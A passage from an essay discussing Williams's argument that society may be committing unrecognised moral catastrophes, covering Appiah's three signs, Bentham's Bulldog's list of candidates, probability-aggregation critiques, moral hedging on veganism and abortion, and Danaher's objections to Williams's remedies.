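Williams thinks the stakes are "particularly high" in the last area, duties to later generations, because present choices might decide between two futures. In one, humanity spreads across the stars and forms billions of colonies that last for millions of years, each with billions of happy people. In the other, a natural disaster wipes out humanity within the next few centuries.

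No other candidate involves numbers of this size. Even on the lowest reading of Williams's phrase, a billion colonies of a billion people, 10¹⁸ people would be alive at once. If each lived for a hundred years and the colonies lasted only a million years, there would be 10,000 generations, and:

10¹⁸ × 10,000 = 10²² lives

If losing a future life counts as much as a death today, then a society that failed to reduce the chance of extinction by one in ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) would do as much harm, on average, as one that let a million people die. Many people distrust this reasoning because it would let a minute chance of saving the far future outweigh the certain relief of every poor person now alive, and neglecting them could also be a catastrophic mistake.

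Another objection is that merely possible people cannot be wronged. If humanity dies out, the inhabitants of the colonies will never exist, so nobody will have lost anything. Marquis's defence of contraception relies on the same idea.

Extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time. With about eight billion people on Earth, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 8,000 would mean a million deaths a year on average. The risk from natural disasters must be far lower, because our species has existed for around 300,000 years and would almost certainly have died out long ago if it had faced such odds every year. So if only people who exist at some time count, Williams's natural disaster falls well short of the benchmark. Nuclear war and engineered diseases might not, because humanity has no comparable record of surviving them.

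Floris (2026) gives a different answer in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, arguing that distant future people already have moral status as "expected persons" and therefore have at least some rights now. The argument is deontological, meaning that it treats duties and rights as mattering in themselves and not only for their results. It works best for people who will probably exist whatever we do, such as those who will have to live with our nuclear waste. It less clearly covers the inhabitants of the colonies, because whether anyone should expect them to exist depends partly on whether we prevent extinction.

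One can also accept that allowing extinction wrongs nobody and still think it terrible. Many consequentialists hold that a world with more happy lives is better, even though the people who would have lived them cannot complain if they never exist. Williams allows for this view, because his benchmark includes victimless wrongs if they are comparable in scale and severity.

Williams adds a second example in case the future is "not quite that fragile". He cites Nick Bostrom's remark, in *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), that a one-year delay in curing old age would result in more deaths than there are people in Canada. In the fable, a dragon that stands for ageing eats thousands of people every day. People have lived with it for so long that they regard it as part of nature, and they are slow to build the weapon that could kill it. By a common estimate, about 100,000 people die of age-related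 causes each day, or 36.5 million a year, and Canada had about 32 million people when Bostrom wrote.

This example largely avoids the problem of merely possible people. The people who die during the year of delay will have existed, and if the cure is only decades away, many of them are alive now. The example depends on whether a cure is possible and whether more research would bring it sooner. It also assumes that death at 85 is a harm society has a duty to prevent. People who think a long life should come to a natural end would deny this.

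### Too many wars or too few

Williams uses foreign wars, which are outside the seven areas, as his example of an issue with no safe choice, since a country may be fighting too many or too few. The worry about fighting too few follows from the argument about distant strangers. More money could help most of the world's poor, but some of the "horribly-oppressed" may need military help.

Both possible errors, waging war and declining to intervene, have recent examples. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 began a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people, but over many years, so the yearly toll was well below a million. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered between 500,000 and 800,000 people in about a hundred days while other countries declined to intervene. Wars like the one in Iraq would be a moral catastrophe only if they were unjust and citizens shared the blame for them. Declining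 to intervene in cases like Rwanda would be one only if there were a duty to rescue foreigners by force and force would have worked.

Pacifism would keep a country out of unjustified wars but leave people like the victims in Rwanda to die. Intervening half as often would not be safe either, since the country might still fight the unjustified wars and stay out of the justified ones.

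## Should the catastrophe be named? Disagreements over the list

Five years before Williams's paper appeared, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah suggested a way to identify the culprits. In a September 2010 column in *The Washington Post*, Appiah asked what future generations will condemn us for. Green (2010), in *What will future generations condemn us for?*, quotes the three signs that Appiah offered:

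- People have already heard the arguments against the practice. The case against slavery was centuries old by the time of abolition.
- Its defenders mostly appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity, as in "how could we grow cotton without them?", and offer no moral argument.
- Its supporters practise "strategic ignorance", as people did who ate slave-grown sugar without thinking about how it reached them.

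Appiah's four contenders were the prison system, industrial meat production, the isolation of old people in institutions, and damage to the environment.

In his Inductive Worry, Williams draws only one lesson from history, that nearly every society has had grave blind spots. Appiah draws a second, that the defenders of past wrongs tended to behave alike. If Appiah is right, history provides some evidence about which present practices are wrong, and it would be odd to ignore it.

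Prisons show how Appiah's approach differs from Williams's. In *We Should Be Ashamed of Our Prisons*, an interview from the same month, Appiah objects mainly to the conditions. Going to an American prison raises a person's chance of being raped and of catching HIV or tuberculosis, and no court imposes these harms as part of a sentence. This objection would hold even if every prisoner deserved to be there, whereas Williams's count of surplus prisoners matters only if those prisoners don't. Appiah also says that the vast majority of prisoners are there for non-violent drug offences. That is wrong on today's figures, which put the share at about a fifth, but his objection to the conditions doesn't depend on it.

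Appiah's first sign rules out wrongs that nobody has raised yet, which are part of what worries Williams. A 2013 post on Econlib defends this, arguing that our descendants will condemn only evil in plain sight. Nobody curses Gavrilo Princip's mother, for example, because she could not have known that her son would assassinate an archduke and set off the First World War. This may well be true of blame, but Williams thinks a sincere mistake can still be a catastrophe, and its victims need help whether or not later generations forgive the people who harmed them.

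### One test, several culprits

*What's headed to history's dustbin?* (Cabaniss 2010), published in the Catholic magazine *Crisis* the day after the column appeared, replied that abortion "perfectly fits" the three signs, although Appiah had left it out. The columnist Ross Douthat explained how it fits in a passage that Good's *What's the Present-Day Equivalent of Slavery?* quotes. The moral arguments against abortion are well known. Its defenders, Douthat says, increasingly argue that women's equality requires it or that a ban would be impractical, and less often that abortion itself is just. Opponents keep trying to show the public ultrasound images and photographs of fetuses, which suggests that people would rather not look.

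The second of these points is the weakest. Many defenders of abortion offer moral arguments, such as that an early embryo has no mental life or that a woman may refuse the use of her body. Women's equality is also a moral consideration, even if Douthat treats it as a matter of necessity. The same problem arises with eating meat, since some meat-eaters cite habit and others argue that animals have no right to life. Whether a practice shows the second sign therefore depends on which of its defenders one considers, and critics tend to notice those with the worst arguments.

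Other writers who took up Appiah's question gave different answers. According to Good, Ezra Klein and Matt Yglesias chose industrial meat and Will Wilkinson chose criminal justice. Green added several more, including the world's tolerance of mass hunger alongside mass obesity. This disagreement suggests that people mostly use the signs to confirm what they already believed, though it doesn't show that the signs are worthless.

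Appiah's three signs also predict only what later generations will think, and later generations could be mistaken. Marginal Revolution's *On which issues will we become less moral?* (2010) asked which practices that now seem outrageous will become acceptable again, and named torture and the loss of privacy as two that already seemed to be on their way. Cabaniss likewise doubts that history is a story of steady progress. Appiah's column itself warns that it can be hard to tell a movement like the abolition of slavery from one like Prohibition while it is happening. An American applying the three signs in 1910 might well have concluded that later generations would condemn drinking. For a moral realist such as Williams, our descendants' disgust would at most be evidence that we had done wrong.

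### Factory farming as the actual catastrophe

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog has no such doubts about factory farming. In a post that takes its title from Williams's paper and calls it "maybe the best paper ever", the blogger writes that a moral catastrophe is possible mostly because one is actually happening, in the "giant animal torture facilities" that produce nearly all our meat.

The case for naming factory farming is strong partly because it needs little theory. Someone who objects to how farms treat animals while they are alive does not need the assumptions behind Williams's pig calculation. They need only hold that severe suffering is bad for whoever undergoes it and that cheap meat does not justify causing it to billions of animals. Bentham's Bulldog adds the historical argument that most past atrocities happened because people had too narrow a view of who matters, so we should now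 include every being that has interests.

That pattern fits slavery and conquest better than it fits some of Williams's other cases. Inquisitors tortured heretics in the name of a just God, and they were wrong about what God wanted at least as much as about who counted morally. Widening the circle of moral concern also doesn't settle whom to include, since people disagree about whether an early embryo has interests at all.

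The post lists twelve possible catastrophes, and readers could easily take them for Williams's own. Six clearly overlap with his: factory farming, animal slaughter, abortion, mass incarceration, neglect of foreigners and neglect of future generations. A seventh, child-bearing, resembles his example of unplanned pregnancies, although it could also cover the view that having any child is wrong. The other five are additions:

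- **Wild animal suffering.** Hunger, disease and predators hurt wild animals in enormous numbers, and people do little about it.
- **Natural fetal death.** If every embryo has a full right to life, miscarriage is a vast loss of life that hardly anyone tries to prevent.
- **Declining birth rates.** These would be a catastrophe if it is very bad for happy people never to exist.
- **Secularism.** It would be disastrous if it sends people to hell. Williams's nearest example, religious indoctrination, is the opposite worry.
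- **Destruction of nature.** Williams mentions conservation only as something that competes with feeding the hungry for money.

The first two additions fit Williams's definition poorly, because nobody inflicts these harms. They could count only if society has a duty to prevent them and some means to do so. Bentham's Bulldog also warns that AI companies may be creating huge numbers of digital minds with interests of their own, and says society should reflect carefully before letting companies do this.

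Bentham's Bulldog believes in only some of the twelve catastrophes, but accepts Williams's conclusion that there are probably wrongs we cannot see. The two differ over where to start. Williams asks readers to set known catastrophes aside so that they will think about unknown ones, which is a reasonable way to make a philosophical point. But a person who is 90 percent sure that factory farming is a catastrophe has a strong reason to work on ending it now, since the animals gain nothing from waiting while society improves its moral knowledge. Someone who is only 5 percent sure has much less reason to put it ahead of everything else.

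### Whether to trust the percentages

A sceptic can attack the list without defending any practice on it. When the post appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong, one commenter objected to the way it combines probabilities. The commenter argued that people are bad at estimating small chances and fail to give lower probabilities to more specific possibilities. Anyone can therefore produce a high total by naming a dozen evils, asking for the probability of each and combining the answers, but this would show only that "people are bad with numbers".

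The commenter also proposed a rule that the chances of the separate evils should not add up to more than the chance that there is any evil at all. This rule is correct only if no two of the evils can both be real. When two fair coins are tossed, their chances of landing heads add up to 100 percent, but the chance of at least one head is 75 percent. Similarly, a person who gives twelve independent candidates a 10 percent chance each can consistently put the chance that at least one is real at 72 percent, although the separate chances add up to 120 percent.

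The psychological part of the objection has better support. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found that people judge an event more probable when its description "unpacks" it into specific possibilities. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this by describing a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 physicians and asking each to estimate the chance of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year of admission, survival for one to ten years, or survival for longer. Only one of these could happen, so the average estimates should have totaled 100 percent, but they were 14, 26, 55 and 69 percent, a total of 164.

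If estimates of moral catastrophes were inflated to the same degree, each 5 percent in Williams's calculation should be about 3 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophe among fifteen candidates would fall from 54 to 37 percent, and it would take 23 candidates instead of 14 to raise it above half. This is only a rough guide, since nobody has shown that moral judgements are inflated as medical ones are. But it suggests that the bias would considerably weaken the Disjunctive Worry but not eliminate it, especially as Williams thinks the full list is much longer than fifteen.

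The research also partly supports Williams. In another of the experiments, Redelmeier and colleagues asked 59 hospital doctors about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the chances of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", which they put at 50 percent on average. The other half saw three more diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 percent. The longer list apparently reminded doctors of diseases they might have overlooked, and Redelmeier and colleagues recommend spelling out the alternatives to reduce overconfidence. A citizen who has never thought about prisons or pigs may likewise start with too low an estimate of the chance of a moral catastrophe.

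Listing examples does not always raise people's estimate of how likely something is. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that typical examples had no effect and atypical ones lowered the estimate. An atypical example such as Williams's hidden second mind could therefore make some readers take the possibility of a present-day catastrophe less seriously.

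A commenter in the LessWrong thread pointed out that the twelve items were never meant to be a complete list. The commenter added that, if the items are independent, someone who is about 94 percent sure that each practice is not catastrophic should still see a 50 percent chance that at least one is. The objector answered that the number of items didn't matter, because the argument exploits people's inconsistency.

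But inconsistency does not show which of a person's estimates is wrong. Suppose someone puts the chance of at least one catastrophe at 10 percent, but gives each of fifteen independent candidates a 5 percent chance. They can raise the total to 54 percent, as Williams would advise, or keep the total and cut each candidate to about 0.7 percent. Cutting the candidates means being more than 99 percent sure that Marquis is wrong about abortion, that Singer is wrong about the distant poor, and so on for the rest. Few people who have read the arguments could honestly claim to be that sure about all of them.

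### When the candidates depend on each other

The calculation's assumption that the candidates are independent is a more serious weakness, because some of them rest on the same moral claim. If animals have no moral standing, then factory farming, animal slaughter and wild animal suffering all come off the list. The table shows how much this dependence affects the result for fifteen candidates, each with a probability of 5 percent.

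| Relation between the fifteen candidates | Chance that at least one is a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All stand or fall together | 5% |
| Three groups of five, with each group standing or falling together | 14% |
| All independent | 54% |
| No two can be true together | 75% |

The first and last rows show the limits on the chance of at least one catastrophe. It can't be lower than the chance of the most likely candidate or higher than the sum of all the candidates' chances.

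Williams mentions candidates that exclude each other but not candidates that support each other, which lower the overall chance of at least one catastrophe. Several of the twelve items from Bentham's Bulldog support each other. The three about animals could form one group, abortion and natural fetal death a second, and neglect of foreigners and of future generations a third. Counting the other five items separately gives eight independent units instead of twelve. If each has a 10 percent chance of being a catastrophe, the chance of at least one falls from 72 to 57 percent. At 5 percent each, it falls from 46 to 34 percent.

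This grouping exaggerates the dependence, since a person can condemn factory farms and still accept painless slaughter. Even so, another item about animals strengthens the argument much less than one from an unrelated part of ethics. Williams's seven areas of possible error help his argument because a mistake about promises, for example, has little to do with a mistake about how to treat animals.

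### Hedging on one candidate at a time

Williams illustrates hedging against a single possible catastrophe by citing Peter Singer's comparison with hunting, in which you shouldn't shoot at something moving in the bushes if you can't tell whether it is a deer or another hunter. Similarly, someone who becomes vegan loses only some convenience and pleasure if animals turn out not to matter, and stops contributing to a great wrong if they do.

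Bentham's Bulldog applies the same reasoning to abortion. The blogger's best guess is that abortion is not murder, but considers even a 5 percent chance "cause for alarm" and would strongly support any cheap way to make abortions much rarer. On the 2025 figure of 1,126,000 abortions, a 5 percent chance that each is equivalent to a murder gives an expected toll of about 56,000 murders a year. Free contraception could be one such measure, although people who think contraception is itself wrong would see a risk there too. A ban would be a much worse hedge because, if fetuses have no moral standing, it would force women to carry pregnancies for nothing, which is close to another of Williams's candidates.

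In *Abortion and Moral Risk*, Moller reports that arguments from moral risk were received differently depending on whether the main example was abortion or vegetarianism, with "palpable" hostility when it was abortion. Moller suggests that the arguments themselves may differ, or that philosophy departments may lack political variety. The arguments do differ in at least one way, since a person who gives up meat bears most of the burden, while restrictions on abortion place it on pregnant women. That is a reason to choose precautions carefully, but anyone who goes vegan just in case should also be willing to consider undemanding precautions about abortion.

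Williams accepts hedges like these one at a time. He objects to relying on them for the whole list, because opposite errors leave no safe choice, precautions compete for money, and people can't hedge against wrongs they haven't thought of. The longer list from Bentham's Bulldog makes the first problem worse, since it includes both declining birth rates and child-bearing.

Williams also considers a more radical form of caution, in which humanity does as little as possible, to the point of deliberately letting itself go extinct. That might reduce the risk of committing something like murder or slavery. But humanity would certainly fail in any duty to make the world better, and a society that did so little would never learn what it had been doing wrong.

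### Whether Williams's own remedies are safe

Williams therefore prefers faster moral learning and a society that can change course easily. This learning requires more than philosophers publishing papers, because the moral and scientific discoveries that could save dolphins from fishing nets do no good until people combine them and persuade fishermen or legislators to act. Williams wants a "marketplace of ideas" in which true ideas spread, but doubts that we have one, because many people reject evolution or believe that vaccines cause autism.

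Williams is willing to consider some drastic sacrifices. If they would speed up progress enough, society might accept more austere lives to pay for science and education, give up some privacy so that researchers can collect more data, and direct medicine towards keeping people productive instead of prolonging the lives of the dying. For flexibility, he suggests laws that expire unless legislators renew them. He gives Prohibition as an example of inflexibility, because Congress wrote the ban on alcohol into the Constitution when it could have just given itself the power to pass one.

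John Danaher, who writes the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, accepts Williams's argument up to this point but then applies it to the remedies. He argues that if we could be wrong in every direction, we could also be wrong about how to learn. An open market in moral ideas might spread errors faster if people are systematically biased towards them, while censorship might block reforms we need. Flexibility is also risky, because revolutionaries have often taken power in the name of a new morality and done terrible things, and constitutions are hard to change partly to stop them. Linch, whose outline of the paper introduced many readers to it, took a similar view in 2021, worrying at least as much about a society's "anti-progress" as about slow progress.

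Flexibility lets a society correct a wrong, but it also lets the society bring one back. For example, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in the United States in 1865, and hardly anyone would want it to expire every twenty years unless Congress renewed it.

Danaher thinks this leaves Williams with a dilemma. If moral uncertainty is everywhere, it is paralysing, and no policy is safer than any other. If some moral beliefs are secure, people should cling to them like "life rafts" and judge every reform by them, which would lead to more conservative policies than Williams's. Danaher himself would cling to negative utilitarianism, which gives reducing suffering priority over increasing happiness, partly because we know more about what causes suffering. Adopting it would make factory farming and extreme poverty more urgent items on the list, while the loss of billions of happy colonies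 in space would matter much less.

The first half of the dilemma is too strong. An action can carry a risk of harm and still be more likely to do good. Doctors can misread a test result, but patients still do better on average when doctors run tests. Williams needs to assume only that people who have more evidence and argue more openly will tend to correct more moral errors than they make. Danaher's point about flexibility is stronger, because making change easier helps only if the people making the changes have learned something.

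Williams himself admits that extreme measures for the sake of progress, especially ones that reduce people's freedom or happiness, "may turn out to be among those needing future reversal". He still thinks they may be justified in the short run because they would help end other catastrophes. He also admits that this reasoning is partly consequentialist, and that preparing to correct a wrong does not make a society blameless while the wrong continues.

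To make the reasoning acceptable to non-consequentialists, Williams imagines a man who is sinking into mental illness and foresees that he will commit murder unless he gets psychiatric help. Most people would say he ought to seek help now rather than go shopping, even though shopping is innocent in itself. But this man knows which crime he might commit, and he has good reason to believe a psychiatrist can prevent it. A society that gives up privacy or comfort to speed up moral progress knows neither what it is doing wrong nor whether the sacrifice will help it find out.
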